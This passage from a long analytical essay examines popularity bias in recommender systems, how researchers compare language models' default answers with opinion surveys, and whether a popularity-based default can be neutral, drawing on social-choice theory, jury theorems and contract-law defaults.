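A result of zero means the recommendations were, on average, as popular as the group's past choices. A list of the most popular films produced the largest increase in popularity. But the four personalized recommenders also showed every group a higher share of popular films than it had rated, and the mismatch was largest for niche users. A company that replaces a popular default with a personalized feed may therefore keep much of the bias.

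When everyone gets the same list of hits, the change is largest for the niche group, who watch few hits. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment. If the films on the list have an average popularity of 30 percent, the change is 50 percent for users whose past films averaged 20 percent, and 200 percent for users whose films averaged 10 percent. The formula does not measure whether users dislike the list.

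A low share of hits can also be a sign of heavy use. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that niche users had rated more films than others, and noted that people who watch a lot eventually run out of popular films. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) also finds that very active users are unusually common among people with niche tastes. These users might still enjoy a hit they had missed. But they supply much of the data behind everyone's recommendations, so a company has a practical reason to keep them.

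Several later studies found similar patterns. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that even blockbuster fans had rated many less popular films. No group received a list that matched its habits well, and the match was worst for niche users. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that most recommenders were less accurate for readers with niche or diverse tastes. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) again found the largest mismatch for niche users and the smallest for blockbuster fans.

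The pattern is less certain than this agreement suggests. Daniil (2026), in *Bias in book recommendation*, reran the 2019 film study and two follow-ups on music and books, which had reached different conclusions. She tested 11 personalized recommenders with every combination of the studies' data and test methods, and up to three ways of grouping users. On the film data, one recommender showed no tendency to favour popular films when it could recommend any film in the catalogue (a correlation of −0.05 between a film's popularity and how often the recommender chose it). When it could recommend only films that the user had rated in the test data, the correlation was 0.80. Popular films are more likely to be in that restricted set, so the second method finds popularity bias in almost any recommender.

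Grouping users differently can reverse the finding about who is worst off. On the music data, Daniil first grouped people by the share of popular artists in their own histories. With this grouping, the recommender HPF raised the average popularity of what niche listeners heard by 150 percent and that of what blockbuster fans heard by 125 percent. When she instead grouped people by a "mainstreaminess" score, which measures how closely a person's listening resembles that of a much larger population, the increase was 93 percent for the niche group and 168 percent for the most mainstream group.

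The accuracy results were more consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, HPF scored 0.28 for niche listeners and 0.36 for blockbuster fans with the first grouping, and 0.26 and 0.38 with the second. Three other recommenders that strongly favoured popular artists were also less accurate for niche listeners under both groupings. Lower accuracy is better evidence of poor service than a mismatch in popularity, although Cañamares and Castells showed that the usual accuracy tests tend to favour popular items. One recommender did not favour popular artists, and gave all three groups artists who were less popular, on average, than those they usually played.

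New studies still separate niche from mainstream users in different ways. The 2025 study of very active users counts people as niche if the average popularity of their items is below the median. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) counts them as niche if popular films make up at most half of what they watch. Someone whose viewing is 60 percent popular films could be niche by the first definition and mainstream by the second.

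Measures of how well recommendations match a person's taste for popular items have faults too. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that comparing averages fails for someone who likes both big hits and obscure songs, because a list of moderately popular songs can have the same average while containing neither. Another common measure sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and compares the proportions. It can detect a wrong mix, but it can give the same score to a list that is too popular and one that is too obscure, and it misses differences within each category. Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, propose comparing the full distribution of popularity in a person's history with the distribution in their recommendations.

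It is also unclear how much people notice. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching recommendations to users' past tastes, describes an early user study and a later one that reached different conclusions. The later study, by Lesota and others, found that people generally do perceive differences between recommenders when asked about the mismatch with their own habits rather than about popularity in general.

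A popular default can serve authors worse, as well as readers and listeners. Daniil also audited Booklens, which Danish public libraries use to suggest books similar to the one a visitor is looking at, without using data about the visitor. It strongly favoured popular books, so it under-represented authors from less popular nationalities. Changing its settings reduced the effect but did not remove it.

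### Comparing a language model's answers with surveys

To find out whose views a language model's default answers reflect, researchers usually give the model questions from an opinion survey, with no information about the user, and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed.

Suppose 50 percent of people agree with a statement, 20 percent are unsure and 30 percent disagree. Asked 100 times, a model agrees 90 times and is unsure 10 times. Total variation distance, a common measure of the gap, is half the sum of the differences, or (40 + 10 + 30) / 2 = 40 percentage points. A distance of zero means the model gives each answer as often as people do. Repeating the calculation for each group shows whose opinions are furthest from the model's default.

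A model can match the whole population well but match every group in it poorly. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size agree with a statement, a model that agrees half the time matches the population exactly but is 30 points away from both groups. In a more extreme example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model is told which group it is answering for but swaps the two groups' rates of agreement. Its overall answers still match the population exactly, but its answers for each group are off by 60 points.

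Two sets of questions from 2023 established this method. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) summarizes their main finding as that models systematically over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extended the comparison to national populations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recounts that models were closer to Western opinion and that their answers varied less than people's. In the American study, the differences followed education, religion and social class, and OpenAI's models trained to follow instructions gave answers closer to those of groups resembling the annotators.

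Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, provide a more recent comparison for Europe. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times in English, without describing a user, and took each model's most frequent answer. They then compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For a question with *R* possible answers, a person's agreement with a model is

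1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / *R*

Averaged over people and questions, agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. People with more education, higher incomes and less financial difficulty agreed more with the models. Agreement among Muslims was 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any social group, and agreement among Protestants was 0.051 higher than among the lowest-scoring religious groups. The largest gap between countries was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria, or about one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

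Country alone explained at least as much of the variation in people's agreement as 15 social characteristics combined, and the two together explained considerably more. An audit would therefore need to look at both countries and social groups to capture differences by class and religion as well as much of the difference between Swedes and Bulgarians.

A low score doesn't prove that the model should change its answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain much of the religious gap, since most models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights. A company might have good reasons to keep those answers even though some groups disagree with them.

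High scores need equally careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that answers 3 has an agreement of 0.6 with everyone. A model that answers 1 has an agreement of 1 with half the people and 0.2 with the rest, so its average is also 0.6. The middle answer gives the worst-off group much higher agreement, even though nobody in the population chose it.

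Two steps in the method remove some of the disagreement it is supposed to detect. Taking the most frequent of 20 answers hides how often a model's answer changes, and DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times to only 15 percent of the questions. The researchers also dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial topics, where the default may matter most.

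Other critics doubt that the answers reveal stable opinions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used questions from GlobalOpinionQA and found that every model it tested gave significantly different answers when only the order of the options or the format of the reply changed. A preference for one position on the list can also look like a political view. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass test, "strongly disagree", would appear substantially authoritarian, whatever the statements said.

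The results also depend on how the researcher extracts an answer. A researcher can read the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, collect many written replies, or ask the model to estimate percentages, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. The results also may not carry over to ordinary use. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that a model may endorse a value in a survey and still write texts that reflect a different one.

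Having a model play different users and report how satisfied they would be may not reliably show which group a default serves badly. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) described people of different countries, ages, education levels and so on to several models, and had the models answer survey questions as those people. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the typical accuracy for a group was 0.83 out of 1, but the typical score on a separate measure of whether the models made the right groups similar or different was only 0.06. A company using simulated users could therefore get a plausible average for satisfaction and still identify the wrong group as badly served.

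Even a perfect comparison of opinions would measure service only indirectly. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet is no worse off if the model disagrees with them about European unification. The survey by Zhang and colleagues came closer, because people in five countries chose between full answers to everyday requests. A company could go further by taking questions that users from each group had asked and having those users rate the answers from its default and from a real alternative.

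## Whether a popular default can be neutral

A company whose popular default serves some group badly can argue that it did not choose the result. On this view, the designers added no opinion of their own, every user counted equally, and the ranking is a factual record of what people watched, so a minority that dislikes the results is objecting to other people's taste.

This answer draws on the moral idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses proposals to build AI systems that act on society's combined ethical views, and this idea is one reason for them. The paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made one such proposal, as writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". An editor who picks a front page casts a larger vote in this sense, and a popularity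 count seems to avoid that. Companies have described their personalized feeds in similar terms. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) cites a Facebook product director who said in 2016 that the company was "not interested in adding our point of view".

The idea that everyone should count equally is itself a view about what matters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* points out that a principle of neutrality based on equality or personal autonomy cannot be neutral about all values. Equality is a respectable reason for a company to defend popularity, but someone who thinks experts should choose the front page would reject it.

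### Three meanings of "neutral"

In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether YouTube's recommendations gave an advantage to videos favouring the terrorist group ISIS. In exchanges Phillips-Brown quotes, Justice Thomas asked whether the algorithm was neutral because it worked the same way for ISIS videos as for videos about Uzbek pilaf. Justice Sotomayor contrasted a neutral algorithm with one a company had built with ISIS to find recruits.

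Thomas meant *equal treatment*, applying the same procedure to every option. Sotomayor was asking about *neutral aim*, the absence of any intention to favour someone. A system could also be neutral in the sense of *equal effect*, if it left nobody better or worse off than anyone else. Political philosophers draw similar distinctions for governments. Alan Patten separates neutrality of treatment, intentions and effects, and *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that John Rawls thought neutrality of procedure, aim and effect could not all hold at once.

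A popularity ranking treats options equally in one sense, the one behind May's theorem, because two videos that swapped audiences would also swap places. But it does not give every video the same chance. In *Algorithms are not neutral*, Stinson (2021) responds to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that people and data are biased but learning algorithms are not. One of Stinson's examples is the head start that older items have over new releases, which does not depend on anyone being biased.

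What the system treats equally also matters. In an example from Phillips-Brown, a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to draw lots. If it draws among the candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, and a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If it draws between the parties first, each party has an even chance, but each Democrat's chance is one in four and each Republican's is one in eight. No draw can give equal chances to both the candidates and the parties. Similarly, a feed that treats all videos equally gives someone who posts ten videos a day ten times as many chances as someone who posts one.

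Neutral aim is the easiest of the three to claim, though Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that outsiders can never fully establish what a decision-maker intended. Phillips-Brown allows that a company can be neutral about one kind of value, such as party politics, if that kind plays no part in its ranking. Someone may still have a fair complaint. Suppose a search engine gives a lot of weight to how well known a topic is, for reasons unrelated to politics. Pages about a small party struggling for attention will then rank low, which keeps the party obscure. The party can object that the company could just as well have given fame less weight. A party whose pages are less relevant under any weighting has no such complaint. Under a popularity ranking, every little-known creator has the small party's complaint, unless popularity is the only reasonable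 basis for the ranking.

A popularity default is least neutral when judged by whether it affects groups equally. Suppose 800 users of a video app watch clips in spoken Norwegian and 200 watch clips in sign language. Each user watches one clip, and each group spreads its views evenly over ten clips, so every spoken clip has 80 viewers and every signed clip has 20. A top-ten list then contains no signed clips, although a fifth of the users watch nothing else. If the 200 had instead watched only two signed clips, with 100 viewers each, those two would lead the list, even though the group would be no larger and would care no more about its clips. Counting one view per person therefore does not give people equal influence over what appears.

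Every other default has unequal effects too. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, and Fisher and colleagues add that even doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. In the last section's example, satisfaction differed between the two groups by 0.6 under the popular default and by 0.05 under the more varied one, so the popular default was much less neutral in its effects.

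### The argument that popularity is a value choice

The argument against neutrality does not depend on bad motives or on any particular group losing out. It has four premises:

1. The same records allow more than one reasonable way to count what is popular.
2. These ways of counting can produce different defaults, each better for some people and worse for others.
3. When they do, the records do not show which count to use.
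4. To justify one count over another, the company then has to appeal to a view about what or who matters.

A company that adopts a popular default in such a case has therefore made a value choice. The two songs discussed earlier illustrate the first two premises, since Y had more plays and X had more listeners. A system can also settle the question even if nobody has asked it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) notes that when nobody has told a language model how to combine a group's preferences, giving a single recommendation also settles how to combine them.

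The argument applies only where reasonable counts disagree. Phillips-Brown makes a similar point about search engines, which aim to show relevant pages. Relevance has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how well known its subject is, and often no single way of weighing them is correct. Other values then have to *supplement* the aim. But pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's home page under any weighting, so putting the philosopher first would *override* the aim. Likewise, a song that leads by plays, by listeners and by ratings over every period is the most popular song. Calling it that requires no value judgment, though whether to show it to newcomers is a separate question.

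A critic might object to the third premise by saying that the purpose of the default determines the right count. For example, if a company wants only to maximize the chance that a newcomer likes the first song, Cañamares and Castells have shown when to rank by likes and when to rank by average rating, so choosing between the two is a technical matter.

Phillips-Brown replies that some purposes are too open to determine what to show, as when a curious child searches for "hurricane" with no particular question in mind. People who open a feed to see what is on usually have a similarly open purpose. The company also has to defend its own purpose, since it could aim to please as many newcomers as possible or to ensure that few of them get a page they cannot use.

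Some philosophers think concepts such as relevance may have a correct weighting. Even if one exists, the viewing records don't contain it, and anyone who proposed one would have to argue for it.

The choice between defaults P and Q in the last section meets all three parts of the definition of a value choice. The satisfaction scores did not settle it, each default was better for one group, and anyone defending either has to say whether total satisfaction or the worst-served group matters more. A third default that scored 0.9 with the larger group and 0.7 with the smaller would do at least as well as P and Q with both groups, so a company could choose it on satisfaction without deciding whose satisfaction matters more.

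### Who counts, how to measure their views and how to combine them

Baum argues that designers who want to avoid thinking about ethics themselves cannot do so by following society's views, because society has no single combined view to find. The result of combining people's views depends on three ethical decisions, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

*Standing* means having one's views included. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers may learn to drive fast, because they save time while everyone else shares the pollution. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13 percent depending on their programming. Feeds ranked by popularity leave people out in a similar way, because the ranking counts viewers but not the person a viral video humiliates.

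*Measurement* is how the system finds out what people think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast but believes that people should drive slowly. A car that learns from watching her will speed, while one that asks for her views will not, and either behavior could be taken to reflect her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated rates ran from −6 percent (valuing the future more than the present) to infinity (not valuing the future at all), and much of the variation seems to come from differences in method.

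*Aggregation* combines the views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Baum thinks that giving each person one vote might have produced a better chatbot, but warns that the same rule can let a majority oppress a minority. The US Senate departs from one vote per person to protect small states, giving every state two seats whatever its population.

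Designers cannot fully hand these decisions back to the public. A company that polled its users on how to count popularity would first have to decide whom to poll and how to combine the answers. Similarly, American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum grants that following society's views can reduce how far designers impose their own, and this is the strongest part of the neutrality claim. An engineer who sets a counting rule and leaves it alone has less control over the next day's front page than an editor does. The difference shrinks if the engineer can see what each rule would put at the top before choosing one. In another paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might exploit all three decisions and concludes that ethics is needed to tell good manipulation from bad.

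### Whether choices show what is good for people

A popularity ranking is factual if it only shows that more people clicked on one item than on another. Companies usually want to claim that the default is also good for the people who see it. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the usual view in research on recommenders, in which the system estimates what users prefer and then recommends good items. This view justifies recommenders by their effect on *welfare*, or how well people's lives go, and assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural research and philosophy have since discredited.

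Inferring welfare from clicks assumes that people prefer what they click on and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. Either assumption can be wrong. A viewer may watch a video because it was at the top of the screen, without preferring it to anything further down. And a viewer who does prefer another hour of videos to an hour of sleep may be worse off for getting it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people asked for truthfulness more often than any other value, yet they sometimes picked answers with more errors. They may have missed the errors. If many people miss the same ones, counting more choices will not help, and a company that trains its model on those choices could unknowingly make it less truthful.

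*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) warns that ranking by past behaviour may amplify such mistakes, because the ranking influences later choices. It looks at suggestions of places to visit, where the user pays for the trip even if the place disappoints. When a suggestion might well leave the user worse off, the paper recommends making a safer one or none.

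In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would want if they were well informed. If that is right, informed preferences are a sound guide to welfare. But viewers usually click before they know what a video contains, so a company that relied on this theory would have to estimate what they would have chosen with better information, and decide how much information and reflection to assume. Baum doubts that more reflection always improves people's views, and mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children.

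How much this matters depends on the product. If most people laugh at a ten-second clip, their reaction is decent evidence that the clip did them some good. The popularity of an answer about pensions is weaker evidence, since people may not find out for decades whether the answer was useful.

### Three objections

The most common objection is that if every default is a value choice, calling popularity a value choice is uninformative. Phillips-Brown quotes the philosopher Louise Antony, who asks, if bias is everywhere and nobody can remove it, "what are we complaining about?" People can still object to the values a company uses to fill the gaps in a ranking, since it could have used others, even though it would be pointless to object that values fill them at all. Date order is also a value choice, one that benefits people who post often, and the argument doesn't show that popularity is worse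 than date order.

Popularity is unusual in how easily people take it for a plain fact, and that can have consequences. Stinson describes a 2019 proposal by the US housing department that would have protected some users of algorithms from claims of discrimination, for example if they had used another company's industry-standard product for its intended purpose. According to Stinson, common recommendation algorithms would pass such a test, although they work worst for people with unusual tastes, who often belong to minorities.

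By definition, whether a decision is a value choice depends on what it does and what it would take to defend it, whatever the team was thinking. This answers another objection, that a team expresses no value when it ranks by number of plays because that column was already in the database. The objection may well be true of the team's motives, and An and Du found that many machine-learning systems apply voting rules that nobody chose deliberately.

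Averaging is a convenient method with unexamined effects. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) observes that researchers who combine people's decision rules tend to default to the arithmetic mean, which can produce rankings that a minority almost never agrees with. Suppose 60 percent of users give a clip one point for each joke and 40 percent take a point away. The average is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points per joke, so the clip with more jokes always ranks higher, just as it would if the minority did not exist. Once somebody points this out, the company has to change the method or defend it. Saving effort can be a good defence for a hobby site with a few hundred visitors, but it is a weak one for a platform with 134 million, because the engineers save a few weeks while the minority gets rankings it disagrees with every day.

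The last objection is that a value choice is not hidden if a company makes it openly. TikTok, for example, publicly announced and named its popular feed. The objection is correct, but an open choice can still be a value choice. Users also learn little from the word "popular" unless the company explains how it measures popularity. Language models are less transparent. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, observes that the norms a model picks up from human feedback stay largely invisible to the public. If a company published every detail, critics would have something definite to argue with, but the choice would still favour the same people.

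### The difference between value-laden and wrong

In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to positions in the seventies. It still ranked near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. Its founders' complaint helped lead to a €2.42 billion fine from the EU, which found that Google had unfairly favoured its own shopping service. Phillips-Brown compares this with a search engine that refuses to return child abuse material even to people looking for it. Both put another value ahead of relevance, but protecting children is a good reason to do so and Google's commercial interest was a bad one.

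To show that a popular default is wrong, a critic has to show that the reasons for it are poor, not only that it rests on a value choice. The reasons might be poor, for example, because another way of counting would have served the excluded group much better and everyone else almost as well. The company has to explain to users of sign language why the number of viewers should decide what they see, not just tell them that it used that number to choose the videos.

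## When the majority's choice is a defensible default

A company can use four respectable arguments to justify a popular default to the people whom the default serves badly. If people don't yet know which side they will be on, majority rule gives them the best chance of getting their way. A majority can be more likely than any one person to be right. Courts often fill gaps in contracts with what most parties would have wanted. And counting everyone's view equally shows respect for people who disagree. All four arguments depend on conditions that only some defaults meet.

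### The best chance of getting your way

Suppose 70 of an app's 100 users prefer default X and 30 prefer default Y. Someone about to join doesn't know which they will prefer. Under majority rule the app shows X, so the newcomer has a 70 percent chance of getting the default they prefer. If the app instead used the preference of a randomly chosen user, the chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. If it chose between X and Y by coin toss, the chance would be 50 percent. A newcomer who cares only about getting the default they prefer should therefore choose majority rule.

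The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed judging voting rules by this standard, and Taylor (1969), in *Critique and comment*, proved Rae's result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Rae–Taylor theorem, each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, gains 1 if the group's decision matches their preference and gains nothing otherwise. Majority rule then gives every person the highest expected gain.

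For example, suppose nine people are deciding whether to replace a default, and each is as likely to want the change as not. They could use majority rule or require two thirds, which means six votes. The two rules give different results only when exactly five people want the change, which happens about a quarter of the time. In that case, majority rule satisfies five people and the two-thirds rule satisfies four. Each person gets their way about 64 percent of the time under majority rule and 61 percent under the two-thirds rule.

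A company seldom knows how likely its users are to prefer one option to another. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) therefore look for rules that, whatever the probabilities are, give at least one person a better than even chance of getting their way. If a rule fails this test, doing the opposite would be at least as good for everybody. The two-thirds rule can fail. If a random five of the nine people want a change each time, the change never happens, and each person gets their way only 44 percent of the time. Always making the change would raise that to 56 percent. Nakada and colleagues prove that with an odd number of people, simple majority is the only non-random rule that always passes the test and treats everyone alike.

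These results are about two options, but a video feed has thousands. The most popular video may be the favourite of only 2 percent of users. Showing it still gives a newcomer the best chance of seeing their own favourite, but such a small chance is a weak reason to show it to all the users who prefer something else. The argument for the majority's choice is much stronger for a setting with two values, such as captions on or off, than for a ranking of videos.

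It also depends on people actually not knowing which side they will be on. A deaf user knows whether they will want captions, and has no self-interested reason to accept a rule because it would suit someone who didn't know. Actual agreement to a rule can also count for little. In an example from Nakada and colleagues, supporters and opponents of a proposal all accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it, which can't be true of both. If users accept a popular default because each of them assumes that their own tastes are common, their agreement rests on the same kind of mistake.

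### When some people have more at stake

Now suppose the app has data on how much each user values the two defaults, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. The 70 users who prefer X value it at 0.6 and Y at 0.5. The other 30 value X at 0 and Y at 1.

| | Value of X to each | Value of Y to each | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 users | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42 | 35 |
| 30 users | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
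| All 100 | | | 42 | 65 |

The majority picks X, though Y provides over 50 percent more benefit. A newcomer who didn't know which group they would join could expect a benefit of 0.42 from X and 0.65 from Y. Majority rule would still be more likely to give them the option they prefer, but Y would be the wiser choice. Reasoning from uncertainty therefore supports the majority's choice only if everyone has about the same amount to gain or lose.

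Y wins under a utilitarian rule, which weights each vote by the voter's stake, because the majority's combined weight is 70 × 0.1, or 7, and the minority's is 30 × 1, or 30. X would win only if the minority made up less than about 9 percent of users.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that these weights produce the largest total benefit, and in *Democracy and Proportionality* they base a theory of democracy on proportionality. They treat equal votes as the special case where stakes are roughly equal, which they consider a reasonable assumption for important political elections. They also say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give a person more power. Playing a song a hundred times in a week would not give someone more power, but being unable to follow a safety video might, which fits Sen's preference for looking at what people are able to do.

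Majority rule may take account of unequal stakes without formal weights. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that in large elections where voting is voluntary and takes some effort, majority rule chooses the option with the larger total benefit, because people with more at stake are more likely to vote. It also proves that no supermajority rule does the same. If users in the example voted in proportion to their stakes, each member of the minority would be ten times as likely to vote as each member of the majority, and Y would win by more than four to one.

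A platform might get a similar result from a poll that takes a few minutes to answer. It can't expect one from a count of views, since watching a clip takes almost no effort. Even a poll works only if answering is about equally hard for everyone. The poll will also miss people who have already left because the default was useless to them, and they may have had the most at stake.

### When the majority is likely to be right

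Some defaults can be factually right or wrong, such as the dose a chatbot gives for a common medicine. The best-known argument for trusting a majority on such questions is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group each judge which of two doses is correct, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are. The majority will be right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three, 75 percent in a group of 11, and 98 percent in a group of 101. The judgments behave like tosses of a coin weighted toward the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them come out wrong.

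The same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more often wrong than right. If each of the 101 judges has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. If a false belief about a medicine is widespread, asking more people makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The theorem extends to questions with more than two answers. People then only have to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. If 40 percent of people would choose the right dose from a list of four and 20 percent would choose each of the others, the right dose will almost certainly come first in a large enough vote.

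The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that all results of this kind assume there is a correct answer before anybody votes. A question of taste may not have one, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions do. More often, nobody has made the question clear. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would be best for the country or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Similarly, if some annotators pick the "better" of two chatbot answers by accuracy and others by tone, the majority's choice may not be a reliable guide to either.

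Competence also varies from case to case. Suppose users describe symptoms that nearly always come from a common illness and occasionally from a rare one. Most people asked for a diagnosis would name the common illness and usually be right. But for patients with the rare illness, the majority would be wrong almost every time. A default can therefore be very accurate overall and still consistently fail an identifiable group.

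Counting more people can reduce accuracy. If a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. This is a good reason to ask pharmacists about doses instead of polling all users, but it is much harder to identify experts on raising a child. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people excluded from political decisions could reasonably object, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent to rule them.

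Independence is probably the condition that popularity counts violate most seriously. If each of the 101 judges copied one of five reviewers, with about 20 followers each, the majority would be right 68 percent of the time instead of 98. People who never copy one another may still make the same mistakes because they read the same misleading article or learned the same outdated rule at school. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example in which voters' errors are so closely linked that a majority of any size is no more accurate than one voter.

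The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which shared evidence usually helps people but sometimes misleads them. A larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its accuracy has a limit. If the evidence misleads voters on 20 percent of questions and helps them on the rest, even a group of millions will get about 20 percent wrong.

Ranking a feed by popularity also makes people's choices depend on one another, so a song's downloads in Music Lab were not all independent opinions. A team that wants to use the jury theorem to defend a default should ask questions that have correct answers, collect judgments from people who haven't seen the current ranking, and check a sample of the majority's answers against a reliable source.

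### Filling gaps with what most people would have wanted

If a contract for the sale of goods leaves out the price, American courts can supply a reasonable one. A common economic argument is that the law should fill such gaps with the terms most parties would have chosen, because this saves them from writing the terms themselves. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs of traders want term A, 20 want term B, and it costs a pair $50 to write its own term. If the law supplies A, the 20 pairs who want B spend $1,000 in total, compared with $4,000 for the other 80 pairs if it supplies B.

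This is close to the usual argument for a popular default, which is that most people get what they want without touching the settings and everyone else can change them. In the contract example, though, the 20 pairs still get the term they wanted, term B, and lose $50 each. The argument is much weaker if people in the minority don't know they can change the default, or if no alternative exists. Many people keep whatever default they are given, so a company can't assume that those who wanted something else have switched.

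In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner explained why the law's default should sometimes be the opposite of what most parties want. One reason is that the majority may find it easier than the minority to change the default. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 users prefer captions off and the other 20 prefer them on. If the default didn't suit them, 90% of the first group would find the setting to change it, but only 50% of the second group would. Leaving captions off by default would then leave 10 people without captions they want, while turning them on would leave 8 people with captions they don't want. The minority's preference is the better default here, even if everyone's disappointment counts the same.

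Ayres and Gertner's other reason is that a default can prompt people to reveal information. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken shaft late for replacement. The court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because, in its view, the carrier could not have known that the mill would have to stop. Ayres and Gertner defended this rule because it gives customers with unusually large potential losses a reason to say so in advance, so the carrier can take more care and charge for it. If carriers had to cover every loss, these customers might keep quiet and pay the same price as everyone else.

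Ayres and Gertner called a rule of this kind a *penalty default*, one that at least one party would not want, which gives that party a reason to reveal information or negotiate. In another example, from American sales law, courts can supply a missing price but generally won't enforce a sale that leaves out the quantity, because the parties can state the quantity far more easily than a court can reconstruct it.

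For a recommender, the choice of penalty depends on who has the missing information. A new user knows what they came for, so an empty page with a search box gives them a reason to tell the system. The company knows how its ranking works and the user doesn't, so a default the company dislikes, such as no ranking until the user picks one, would give it a reason to explain the options clearly. But a penalty default is useful only if people can respond to it. A teenager who isn't legally allowed to agree to personalization can't negotiate a better feed, so making the default worse would achieve nothing.

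### An equal say for everyone

The democratic argument starts from the fact that people disagree about what is good, and nobody has a natural authority to settle the matter for everyone else. If each person's view counts equally, the losers dislike the result but had as much influence over it as any winner. With two options, May's theorem supports majority rule as the way to count. The argument doesn't depend on the majority being right or on the total benefit being large. It does assume that equality matters, but many people on the losing side share that value.

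According to *Voting Squared Quadratic Voting in Democratic Politics* (2015), majority rule is fairer than rule by one person or by a minority, but not obviously fairer than requiring two thirds or a consensus. For defaults, majority rule has a clear advantage over both, because they make it easier for a minority to keep the default the company chose. If a change needed everyone's consent, a single satisfied user could block it.

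The argument for using the majority's choice is strongest when a group has to share one result. A country can't have two speed limits on the same road, and a city's information screen shows the same text to everyone who walks past. A feed can show different videos to different people, so if 30 percent of an app's users want something else and the app can easily provide it, giving them the majority's choice needs a further justification.

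An equal say also requires people to know they are taking part in a decision. Before an election, voters can hear the other side and try to change minds. People who finish a video are not knowingly voting on a default, and those who will see the default had no chance to argue for something else. A company that wants to rely on the democratic argument would have to ask its users what the default should be.

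### Minorities that always lose

People can accept losing a vote more easily if they expect to win others. Suppose an app with 100 users settles 20 questions by majority vote, and each vote goes 70 to 30. If tastes on one question are unrelated to tastes on the others, a typical user loses about 6 of the 20 votes and has about a 2 percent chance of losing more than half. If the same 30 people are in the minority each time, they lose all 20.

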